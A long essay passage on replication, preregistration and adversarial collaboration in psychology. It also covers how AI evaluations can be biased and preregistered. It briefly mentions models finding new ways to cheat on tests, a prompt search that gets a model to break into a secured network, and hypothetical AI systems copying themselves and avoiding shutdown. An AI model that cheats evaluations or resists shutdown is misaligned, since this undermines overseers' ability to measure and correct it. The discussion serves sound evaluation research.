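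In 2020, Many Labs 5 tested the objection about endorsement directly. It took ten of the studies whose original authors had raised concerns, revised the procedures after expert review and repeated the studies with much larger samples. The typical correlation was 0.05 with the revised procedures and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. This is good evidence that poor copying was not the main problem in those ten cases. How often psychology findings replicate still depends on the definition of success. A project covering the social and behavioural sciences applied 13 definitions to its replications and got success rates from 29 to 75 percent, in results published in April 2026.

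### Results before and after registration

If flexible analysis inflates results, registration should reduce the number of positive ones. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later.

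All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the later trials found significant benefits on some other heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main result, between 48 and 56 percent of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the 57 percent for the earlier trials.

This is suggestive, but registration coincided exactly with the change of period, so nobody can separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. The institute also became more involved in designing trials. About 60 percent of trials used placebos in both periods, so Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a shift from testing against placebos to testing against effective drugs, but they said their study could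 not establish a cause.

In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Lakens compared psychology papers published in roughly the same years. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of 152 ordinary papers but only 44 percent of 71 registered reports. Here too, something other than the format could explain the gap, because researchers choose the format themselves and may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt. Many of the registered reports were replications, for example, but even among the 30 that were not, only half had positive results.

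The 96 percent figure is suspiciously high even without the comparison. If a field tested only true hypotheses, and each study had a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect, about 90 percent of its studies would succeed. Many psychology studies have had a much lower chance than that. Selection of some kind almost certainly inflated the ordinary papers' success rate, though the comparison can't show how much registration would reduce that inflation.

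### Stereotype threat

In 1995 Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson proposed a source of unfairness that affects a whole test, so Judge Grady could not have found it by reading the questions. They gave Stanford students a hard verbal test. Black students who were told that it measured their ability did worse than those who were told it was only a problem-solving exercise. Steele and Aronson suggested that people perform worse when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group, and they called this effect stereotype threat.

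Steele and Aronson adjusted their results for students' earlier SAT scores, but newspapers and textbooks often reported that the Black–white gap itself disappeared without stereotype threat. If SAT scores predict 10 right answers for one group and 12 for the other, and each group does as predicted, the adjusted scores are equal even though the groups still differ by two questions. The experiment was evidence that threat can widen a gap, but it did not show that threat explains all of it.

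Researchers soon extended the idea to women and mathematics. Most of their studies were small. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who became known partly for this research, later called many of the field's past practices "borderline dishonest".

Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, ran a registered report with 2,064 Dutch pupils, most of them 13 or 14. They calculated that they would need 278 girls if the girls' scores were independent. Because classmates tend to have similar scores, they multiplied that number by 3.4 and planned for 946, then tested 1,036. Girls who read that boys and girls had performed differently on the test averaged 11.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 11.6 for girls who read that there was no difference. After a correction for guessing, the effect was −0.05 standard deviations, with a margin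 of error from −0.18 to 0.07. That is smaller than the average of 0.22 in earlier studies of schoolgirls. The effect also didn't depend on how anxious the girls were about mathematics or how much they identified with it.

Only a sixth of the schools the researchers first approached took part, so they gave up their planned random sample and recruited whichever schools were willing. The journal's editor approved the change, and the researchers reported it. The change limits how far the result applies to other Dutch schools, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

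The latest test is the *Registered Replication Report* by Stoevenbelt and colleagues, which repeated a 2005 experiment on women and mathematics in several laboratories. The original experiment found an effect of −0.82 standard deviations among 45 women, while the eight replications found an effect of −0.006 among 822 women, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.14. In a study of 45 women, an observed effect must be about 0.6 to reach significance, so if journals publish only significant results, the published studies of that size will greatly exaggerate any small effect.

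In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Mary Murphy argues that stereotype threat is an experience that does not always lower scores. She thinks it does so only when the test is very hard, the stereotype is active, and either the person's future or the group's reputation is at stake. She adds that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened since the 1990s.

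These conditions are plausible, and some were proposed before the replications failed. Stoevenbelt and colleagues acknowledged that their tests may have been too easy. But like the replications, the early experiments had no consequences for students' futures, and both used much the same instructions to put the group's reputation at stake. It is therefore hard to dismiss the replications on those grounds while keeping the original successes as evidence. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replication, asks the theory's supporters to state in advance when the effect should appear. They could do this in a registered plan that, for example, sets a minimum test difficulty for a result to count.

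Studies of women can't show what happens to Black students. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, designed *PSA005* to test about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites, with three ways of increasing threat and three of reducing it. Murphy co-wrote the protocol, which appeared in 2020, so a null result would be harder for her to dismiss. The organisers were working on the final analyses in December 2024, and Murphy still described a study of this kind as in progress in early 2026.

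### The growth-mindset trial

A large registered study can also find an effect. In 2019 David Yeager and colleagues reported a trial of teaching ninth-graders a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their intellectual abilities. It included about 12,500 students in 65 American public schools chosen to represent the country. Half the students completed two online sessions on this belief, less than an hour in all, and the other half completed similar sessions about the brain.

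A separate research company collected the data, so the psychologists who developed the sessions could not influence which students took part or how grades were recorded. The researchers also preregistered their main analysis, which focused on lower-achieving students. The sessions raised those students' average grade by 0.10 points on a scale where a full letter grade is one point. If each student takes four core courses, that is like two in five students raising their grade in one course by a letter. MDRC, a research organisation that analysed the data independently, reached a similar conclusion.

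Critics could still call this effect trivial, and supporters could answer that an hour-long online program costs almost nothing. A 2023 review by Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne found little benefit in the best mindset studies, while another review that year found more promising effects among struggling students. These disagreements are mostly about how widely the result applies and whether it is worth acting on. Preregistration can't resolve them, but it made this result much harder to attribute to the researchers' choice of analysis.

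### When researchers depart from their plans

A preregistered plan helps only if someone compares it with the published paper. In 2021 Aline Claesen and colleagues did this for the studies that *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge between 2015 and 2017. Every study departed from its plan, and only one fully disclosed all its departures. Some departures were probably harmless, such as recruiting a few extra people, but readers who trusted the badge couldn't tell which ones were.

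Even leading advocates of preregistration have wrongly described an analysis as preregistered. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, reported that four laboratories had replicated their own new findings 86 percent of the time. They attributed this to rigorous methods, such as large samples and preregistration. They also wrote that they had preregistered the analyses, but two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, pointed out that they had not done so for their central claim that rigour explained the high replication rate. Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam, checked the project's public files in March 2024 and found a plan for analysing the replications but none for that claim.

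The project originally set out to study whether effects shrink as scientists repeat an experiment. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, citing the false statement about preregistration and the fact that people who already knew the data had chosen the measures and analyses. The study also had no comparison group of laboratories using ordinary methods, so even a perfect registration would not have shown that rigour caused the high success rate. The critics could prove their main point only because the project's old plans were public.

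### The "Gold Standard Science" order

By 2025 the replication problem had become a national political issue. In May President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which requires federal agencies to use science that meets standards including reproducibility, transparency, openness about uncertainty and freedom from conflicts of interest. Most scientists would endorse those standards. But the order also has each agency appoint a senior official to oversee alleged violations, and thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that political appointees could use the order to discredit research they disliked. The administration replied that it was restoring public trust and pointed to real failures to replicate.

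The critics' worry is reasonable even if every official applies the standards honestly to each study. If half of all studies would fail a strict check, an official who checks only the unwelcome ones can discredit half of those and leave the welcome ones untouched. Preregistration is supposed to prevent the same kind of selection among analyses. Agencies could reduce the problem by choosing studies for review at random, or before anyone knows their results.

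### Choices open to an AI evaluator

People who test AI have at least as much freedom as psychologists. After seeing a disappointing result, an evaluator can:

- test another version of the model, or compare it with weaker rivals;
- reword the prompt, or change how randomly the model picks its words;
- allow more time, tools or attempts;
- replace the grader, or rewrite its instructions;
- start or stop counting refusals, blank answers and suspected cheating as failures;
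- remove tasks that now look faulty;
- run more tests until the gap looks significant;
- put a different measure in the headline.

Three prompts, two harnesses, two graders and two rules for blank answers already allow 24 analyses. If two models are equally good and chance typically moves the gap between them by 2 points, the best of 24 independent analyses for the evaluator's preferred model would put it ahead by almost 4 points on average. Real analyses overlap, so the bias would be smaller, but a reader who sees only one of them can't estimate it.

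*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers fix the model, its settings and the exact prompts, and disclose any pilot tests. Disclosing pilots matters more for AI than for psychology because they are so cheap to run. All the computing for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of AI reasoning, cost less than five dollars. Someone could run such a study privately, keep the analysis that worked and then register it as a prediction. That study's researchers disclosed that they had already seen some accuracy figures for one model when they registered, but outsiders usually have to take such statements on trust.

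### Preregistered AI evaluations in 2026

One way around this is to make predictions about models that don't exist yet. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered their complete method on 25 March 2026. They couldn't name the next models, so they registered a rule that included mid-tier conversational models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI after that date and excluded "mini" and other special versions. They ran the official test on the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, and used five later ones to check whether the result lasted.

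Other researchers rely on technical locks. Before testing three leading models, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, prompts, pass marks and grading scripts in a system that records every later change. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) includes a digital fingerprint of every script, and the analysis stops if a file no longer matches. These locks prevent researchers from making unnoticed edits, but they don't prevent private trial runs.

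Repeating the whole test protects against a different error, a false positive produced by chance. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, counts a hypothesis as supported only if it passes in two complete runs. If each run has a 5 percent false-positive rate, random error alone would produce two passes 0.25 percent of the time.

Registration has also made some failures visible. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, fixed 13 outcomes in advance, scored the final test once and found that nine came out exactly as specified. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out medical information that people need, lists its departures from its plan. One was to score blank answers from GPT-5.2 as harmful omissions instead of excluding them. Under the original rule, five of the six models showed the predicted problem, and GPT-5.2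 fell short of significance. The registration lets readers see that GPT-5.2's result depends on how its blank answers are treated.

All of these are research papers, not system cards or government assessments, where choosing a flattering analysis could affect a model's release.

### A plan for models that change every month

Reviewers can take months to approve a registered report, and by then a company may have replaced the model. An evaluator could instead have one standing plan reviewed in advance and apply it to each new release. The plan would have to separate what stays fixed from what nobody can know yet:

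| Part of the test | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A rule for which releases count | Their names and number |
| Tasks | An unpublished set, with grounds for removing a task | New tasks, with a separate score |
| Setup | A standard harness, and a budget for improving on it | How engineers spend that budget |
| Scoring | The grading script and the rules for refusals and blank answers | Behaviour that nobody foresaw |
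| Conclusion | The result that would count as a yes | Other findings, labelled exploratory |

The setup is the hardest part to preregister, because a plan that fixes every prompt may underestimate a new model that works best with different ones. An evaluator could allow, say, 40 hours of engineering for each model on practice tasks, then freeze the setup and run the real tasks once. This treats models equally without making them all use a setup that suits only some.

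Evaluators should handle unforeseen behaviour with a procedure instead of a fixed rule. If a model finds a new way to cheat, reviewers could decide how to score those runs without knowing which model produced them, and the evaluator could publish the score with and without credit for those runs. The evaluator should also repeat a few old tasks regularly, since a company can change how its servers run a model without changing the model's name. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that models on shared servers failed a preregistered test of reliability.

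A preregistered plan should not stop evaluators from searching for dangerous abilities. If someone tries 50 prompts and the last one gets a model to break into a well-secured network, the break-in is real, however many attempts came before it. The evaluator only has to report the other 49, which indicate how hard the ability was to find. Strict plans are more useful for claims that one model is better than another, or that a model lacks an ability, because an evaluator can get either result by choosing the right setup.

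Test designers need to plan their choice of tasks even earlier. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks whether the designers published their intended claims and their criteria for choosing tasks before they built the test. Without that step, a company could discover that its own model does well on a test, then register a plan to use it and follow the plan perfectly. Competitors would have more reason to accept the result if they had helped to write the plan.

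## Adversarial collaboration

Even a preregistered plan can favour the theory of the researchers who wrote it. In an adversarial collaboration, scientific opponents design the study together, after each has stated what results would count against their theory. If one side proposes a definition or a task that favours its theory, the other side can object.

### The procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method because he disliked the usual way of arguing in journals, where each side publishes replies to the other. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, adapted his approach into a protocol, which goes roughly like this:

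1. The opponents agree on a question that a study could answer.
2. Each side writes down what it expects and which results would change its mind, at least to some extent.
3. They design the first study together, including a repeat of any unpublished experiment whose result they dispute.
4. An arbiter whom both sides trust records the predictions, settles disagreements and collects the data.
5. Both sides work from the same data. The arbiter controls it, and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
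6. They write one paper, in which each side gets a limited space to explain what it still disputes.

Under the protocol, opponents should also expect the first study to be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment. Someone who dislikes a result can nearly always think of a reason the study was unfair, and this rule makes them test that reason.

### Two early collaborations

Mellers and her co-authors thought the method was new until Edwin Locke told them it wasn't, as their *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges. Locke had published a similar project with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez in 1988. Erez had found that people work harder towards a goal if they help to set it. Latham had found that an assigned goal works as well if it is equally difficult. With Locke as go-between, Erez and Latham compared their procedures and ran four experiments together.

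Most of the conflict between Latham's and Erez's results came from how their experimenters had assigned the goals. Latham's experimenters gave people a reason for the goal, while Erez's only told them what it was. Assigned goals worked about as well as goals set jointly when the experimenter explained them, and worse when the experimenter was curt. Both researchers had reported real results, and neither could have found the cause of the conflict by rereading their own paper. The experiments could not show how often real managers explain the goals they assign, which a company would need to know before choosing a policy.

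Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about why people get a well-known puzzle wrong. Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman believed people judge by how well Linda resembles each description. Hertwig thought some people misread "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

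To separate the two explanations, Hertwig proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". He predicted that the error would disappear, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions:

| Experiment | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: with one unrelated description | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
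| 2: with no other description (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: with five others, which students ranked first (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in experiments 1 and 3, and Hertwig's in experiment 2. In experiment 3, the gap of 8.5 for "and are" barely exceeded its margin of error of about 7.8. Both agreed that other descriptions lead people to compare, which makes the error more likely. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause, and Kahneman that people sometimes avoid the error. Kahneman still considered Hertwig's explanation refuted in experiments 1 and 3 and doubted that it explained experiment 2.

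Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people. They found the error again for Linda but not for a second character, James, and according to FORRT they found no support for Hertwig's explanation. The collaboration had not settled whether that explanation was right, so its main achievement was to sharpen the question for others to answer.

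### The Cogitate test of two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent example, Cogitate, compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan in February of that year, four months before the researchers announced their first results.

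*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. Proponents of both theories helped write the predictions and the criteria for failure, but researchers who were committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

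| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read out what a person sees? | The front must carry it | Best at the back; the front adds nothing | Both areas carried the type of picture, but the front carried little or nothing about which picture it was or which way it faced |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | The back stayed active, but information about which way a face pointed soon faded; the front had no second burst |
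| Which areas synchronise? | Front and back, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | The planned analysis supported neither; a later one found brief links between front and back |

The missing second burst is harder to dismiss, because the same frontal areas responded strongly when the picture appeared. The evidence against lasting synchrony at the back of the brain is weaker, because only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas needed to test integrated information theory, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and published each side's interpretation alongside their own.

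The project set off a new dispute before its full results came out. In September 2023, 124 scholars signed a letter calling integrated information theory "pseudoscience". According to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, some of them objected that news coverage of the first results had presented the theory as a leading one. Liad Mudrik, one of Cogitate's leaders, answered that her team had tested the theory and falsified one of its predictions.

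The two camps were partly talking about different claims. IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) argue in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Ferrante and colleagues also say that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested claims about where and when things happen in the brain. A theorist could give up those claims and keep the mathematics. The letter's signers had never agreed that this was the right test, so they had no reason to feel bound by it. Opponents who write a plan together commit only themselves, and their choice of which theories to compare can annoy people who prefer a third.

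Proponents of both theories are still taking part in tests. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, from the integrated information side, and Lionel Naccache, from the workspace side, co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which covers monkeys and mice. Other researchers have lost patience with such theories. In *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, Highfield (2026) describes a new article in which two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, conclude that the theories have not proved their worth.

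### The case for the method, and three objections

The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock want journals to make adversarial collaboration a normal part of peer review. *Keep your enemies close* (Clark, Costello, Mitchell and Tetlock, 2022) argues that open science cannot stop researchers from picking definitions that protect their favourite theory. I find this convincing. If a researcher who wants to show that IQ tests are unbiased preregisters Cleary's definition of bias, and an opponent preregisters Thorndike's, both could follow their plans perfectly and still contradict each other.

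Evidence that adversarial collaboration works comes mostly from people who finished their projects. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects. The 29 who took part mostly reported more work than usual, little personal conflict and a better paper. They rarely gave up their theories. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so these answers probably make the method look easier than it is.

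The most obvious objection to adversarial collaboration is that it takes too much time and money. Cogitate ran from January 2020 to August 2024, according to the University of Birmingham's *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*. That is far too slow for testing an AI model. But Cogitate needed brain scanners and surgical patients, while Mellers needed only questionnaires. Many AI tests are closer to hers in the time and money they take.

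Critics can also suspect that only moderates volunteer. If moderates from each side reach an agreement, their allies may disown them. Cogitate did not have this problem, because its participants included Tononi and Stanislas Dehaene, the best-known advocates of the two theories. The problem is more serious in politically charged disputes, where people may lose their allies' trust just by being willing to work with the other side.

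The third objection is that opponents may protect themselves with predictions too loose to fail. How far a result should move a reader between theories A and B depends on how likely each theory made it:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}$$

If A gave the result a 90 percent chance and B gave it 20 percent, the result multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4.5. If B gave it 80 percent, it multiplies them by only 1.125, however large and careful the study was. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) describes a related problem in consciousness research, where several theories make the same predictions about the same brain areas, so a failed prediction can count against all of them without helping researchers choose between them. An arbiter can reduce the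 problem by asking both sides for probabilities at the start and cancelling the study if they are too similar.

### Why it was rare in intelligence research

Clark, Isch and colleagues argue in *Assume a can opener* that adversarial collaboration matters most where the policy stakes are high and the subject is politically charged. Intelligence research fits that description, yet none of the 17 projects that Isch and colleagues list concerns IQ tests. The closest the two camps came to a joint work was a 1981 book by Hans Eysenck, who argued that genes strongly influence IQ, and his opponent Leon Kamin. Each wrote his own half and then a rejoinder, but they did not design a study to test their disagreement.

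Part of the reason is that many critics thought a shared paper would give respectability to claims they considered racist. Philippe Rushton, one of the main advocates of a genetic explanation of the Black–white gap, headed the Pioneer Fund from 2002. No experiment could settle the most heated question either, because nobody can randomly assign children to grow up Black or white. Much of the argument was also about what schools and employers should do with the scores, which data alone could not resolve. None of this prevented joint work on narrower questions, such as whether the gap was shrinking.

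Opponents did argue about that question in *Psychological Science* in 2006. The economist William Dickens and James Flynn analysed nine norm samples from four tests and estimated that Black Americans had gained 4 to 7 IQ points on white Americans between 1972 and 2002. Rushton and Arthur Jensen replied that Dickens and Flynn had left out tests with smaller gains or none, including the Wonderlic. Dickens and Flynn answered that the samples for those tests did not allow a sound comparison.

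Both sides chose their tests after seeing the results, so readers could not tell whether each side had chosen tests for the reasons it gave or found those reasons afterward. The choice also mattered because average scores varied with age. In Dickens and Flynn's data, the average IQ for Black Americans fell from about 95 at age four to about 83 at age 24, or 0.6 points a year. Comparing a sample with an average age of 10 with one of 15 could therefore create or hide a change of three points.

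They could instead have agreed on rules for age, sampling and weighting, then made predictions about test editions that publishers had not yet released. One new edition would not have been enough. Suppose that two editions appear 12 years apart, each with norms from 250 Black and 1,500 white people. At Dickens and Flynn's rate the gap should shrink by about 2.2 points, but the standard error of the change is

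$$\sqrt{2} \times 15\sqrt{\frac{1}{250} + \frac{1}{1500}} \approx 1.4$$

An observed change of 2.2 points would not rule out a true change of zero. Averaging four such pairs of tests would halve the standard error to 0.7, small enough to distinguish a gain of 2.2 points from no gain. If they had made a joint plan in 2006, they would have seen this and perhaps waited for the data.

### The Hastings Center report

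Researchers who study the genetics of behaviour have since tried a different form of cooperation. In 2023 the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published a report on social and behavioural genomics, the search for links between DNA and outcomes such as education. Its 19 authors included leading researchers in the field, sceptics such as Eric Turkheimer, and the historian Nathaniel Comfort, a prominent critic.

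They all agreed that a study comparing racial or ancestry groups on a sensitive trait needs a compelling justification before anyone conducts, funds or publishes it. The justification must include a convincing argument that the study could produce valid results. Some of them would also require that the study's social benefits outweigh its risks. They would therefore disagree about a study that is scientifically sound but likely to do more harm than good.

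Ulric Neisser's unanimous report on intelligence had not shown readers its members' disputes in this way. But the Hastings group made no predictions and ran no test, so no member could be proved wrong. *Adversarial Collaboration*, by the bioethicist Daphne Martschenko, a member of the group, compares opponents to chess players who follow shared rules. Martschenko sees adversarial collaboration partly as a way to tell the public about contested research responsibly. That aim is worthwhile, and more achievable than changing minds when people disagree about acceptable risk.

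### Forecasters who disagree about AI

Tetlock also helped bring the method to AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he co-founded, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. They spent eight weeks reading and debating one another's arguments. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the institute published the results in 2024:

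| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer together. The best they found was a report by METR or a similar evaluator that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that learning whether such a report had appeared would close only about 5 percent of the gap. To move from 0.12 to 20 percent, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, and few events this decade could be that informative.

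Much of the disagreement concerned the more distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent to a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. This suggested that they differed less about whether powerful AI would be dangerous than about how soon it would arrive and how people would respond. These forecasts are now dated, because the models of early 2023 were far weaker than today's.

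In a more recent collaboration, the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own research, published a joint article in 2025 with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* had argued that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did. The two groups agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, that AI might still fail at mundane tasks, that alignment was unsolved and that governments needed to understand what AI companies were doing.

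Policymakers can act on that list whichever group is right about the timing. Finding out which group is right would require a prediction on which the two disagree, because the result of a shared prediction wouldn't change the odds between them.

### A test of week-long software tasks

METR's latest time horizon, about a work week at a 50 percent success rate, is a suitable subject for an adversarial collaboration. Suppose a forecaster expects the same success rate on ordinary company tasks of that length, while a sceptic who has read Naam's comparison with companies' internal data expects 20 percent.

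They first have to agree on whose week they mean, since METR's figure refers to newcomers to a project. A job that takes an insider a week would be a much harder test than METR's claim implies. The two sides might then sign the following plan:

| Decision | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Tasks | One recent job from the private records of each of 40 companies, which a skilled newcomer has completed in 30 to 50 hours |
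| Model | The best public model on a fixed date, with one attempt per job |
| Setup | The forecaster prepares the tools and prompts on separate practice jobs, within a set budget |
| Marking | Engineers at each company decide whether they would use the work, without knowing whether a person or a model did it |
| Disputes | The arbiter rules on cheating and faulty tasks before seeing the marks |
| Result | 16 or more successes favour the forecaster, 12 or fewer favour the sceptic, and 13 to 15 favour neither |

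If the true success rate is 50 percent, the result will favour the forecaster about 92 percent of the time and the sceptic less than 1 percent of the time. If the rate is 20 percent, the result will favour the sceptic about 96 percent of the time and the forecaster 0.3 percent of the time. Fourteen successes would be only 1.8 times as likely under the forecaster's prediction as under the sceptic's, so it makes sense for them to agree beforehand to treat that result as inconclusive.

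Paying newcomers $100 an hour for about 40 hours on each of the 40 jobs would cost around $160,000. The sceptic might object that requiring a newcomer to finish each job excludes the messiest ones. To avoid a dispute afterwards, the arbiter could score the unfinished jobs as a separate set.

Each side should also write down what it would concede. If the models do poorly, the forecaster would accept that METR's horizon overstates what they can do in ordinary software jobs. If they do well, the sceptic would accept that the horizon applies to such jobs, but not necessarily to law or nursing. Each could then propose one follow-up. The sceptic might choose jobs that require questioning a customer, and the forecaster might repeat the test with a newer model and fresh tasks.

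The two sides could run all of this on a public model without special access. If they disagreed about an unreleased model, one side might well be the developer that controls access to it.

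## Independent evaluators

An independent evaluator is an organization that tests AI systems, that no developer owns or controls, and that earns the same whatever it finds. When a developer is party to a dispute and also controls access to the model, its opponents need someone else to test the model. They will accept the result only if they think the developer had no power over the tester.

A body can meet that definition and still depend on the developer in other ways. It helps to split independence into six parts:

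- ownership: who can replace the evaluator's leaders;
- funding: who pays, and could stop paying after an unwelcome result;
- staff ties: whether the testers used to work for the developer, hope to work for it, or are close to people who do;
- choice: who picked this evaluator over a stricter or more lenient one;
- access: what the evaluator may see, and who can withdraw permission;
- publication: who decides what the public gets to read.

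None of the best-known arrangements in intelligence testing did well on all six.

### The Educational Testing Service

Carl Brigham, who retracted his study of the Army data in 1930, had also led the development of the SAT. In the late 1930s Harvard's president, James Conant, backed a plan to merge the main American testing organisations, and Brigham fought it. He expected an organisation that owned a test to care more about promoting it than about finding out whether it worked. The merger went ahead after he died, creating ETS, which opened in 1948.

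ETS has no shareholders, but it depended on income from its tests, and its own staff did much of the research on them. Anne Cleary worked there when she defined test bias and found that the SAT showed little of it. Later studies using her definition found no bias against Black students, so working for ETS doesn't seem to have skewed her result. But a critic who prefers Thorndike's definition can fairly complain that ETS helped choose the standard for judging its own test.

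Outsiders could check claims about coaching more easily. ETS and the College Board long told students that coaching barely raised SAT scores, while commercial coaching schools advertised large gains. In 1979 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, estimated that one company's students gained about 25 points on each half of the test. In 2001 Derek Briggs, then at Berkeley, put the usual gain at about 15 points out of 800 in mathematics and 6 to 8 out of 800 in the verbal section. ETS had been closer to the truth than the advertisements, and a sceptic could accept that more easily from Briggs because he used a government survey that neither side controlled.

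Outsiders took much longer to check for item bias, because they needed students' answers to each question. Roy Freedle, a former ETS researcher, reported in 2003 that Black students did slightly worse on easy verbal questions than white students with the same total score, and slightly better on hard ones. ETS statisticians rejected his method. The first outside check of his finding came seven years later, in 2010, when Maria Veronica Santelices and Mark Wilson at Berkeley corrected some of the problems with his method and still found the pattern in verbal questions. The College Board disputed their result.

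### Outside reviews and shared standards

Oscar Buros, who taught at Rutgers University, wanted test buyers to have something like the consumer magazines that compared household goods. From 1938 his *Mental Measurements Yearbooks* printed signed reviews of tests on the market, often two or more of the same test, by specialists the test's publisher had not chosen. This gave good protection against publishers influencing who reviewed a test or whether the review was printed. Reviewers' access to evidence was more limited, since they mostly worked from the test, its manual and published research. They could tell that evidence was missing but couldn't see what was in the publisher's files.

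Buyers were also free to ignore the reviews. In the 1965 edition, Arthur Jensen reviewed the Rorschach, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. He suggested measuring progress in clinical psychology by how quickly the field gave up the test, but psychologists still use it.

In 1954 a committee of the American Psychological Association, chaired by Lee Cronbach, set out the evidence test publishers should provide. Since 1966 the association has issued such standards jointly with two educational research organisations, most recently in 2014, and federal guidelines on hiring tests refer to them. Nobody enforces the *Standards* directly, and a publisher may still gather all the evidence itself. Their main benefit is that critics can make objections without needing to be trusted, because anyone can check, for example, whether a manual reports the standard error of measurement.

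### The Pioneer Fund

Wickliffe Draper, heir to a textile fortune, set up the Pioneer Fund in 1937. Its first president, Harry Laughlin, was a eugenicist who had advised Congress on restricting immigration. The fund later supported Jensen, Philippe Rushton and Linda Gottfredson, and it paid for much of Thomas Bouchard's Minnesota study of identical twins raised apart. Bouchard said the fund put no restrictions on his work, and nobody has shown that its money changed his results.

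A funder can skew a field's literature without changing any result. Suppose ten equally honest researchers study a question, and three find support for one answer while seven find support for another. If each publishes one paper, 30 percent of the papers support the first answer. If a funder pays those three to publish four papers each, their share rises to 12 out of 19, or 63 percent.

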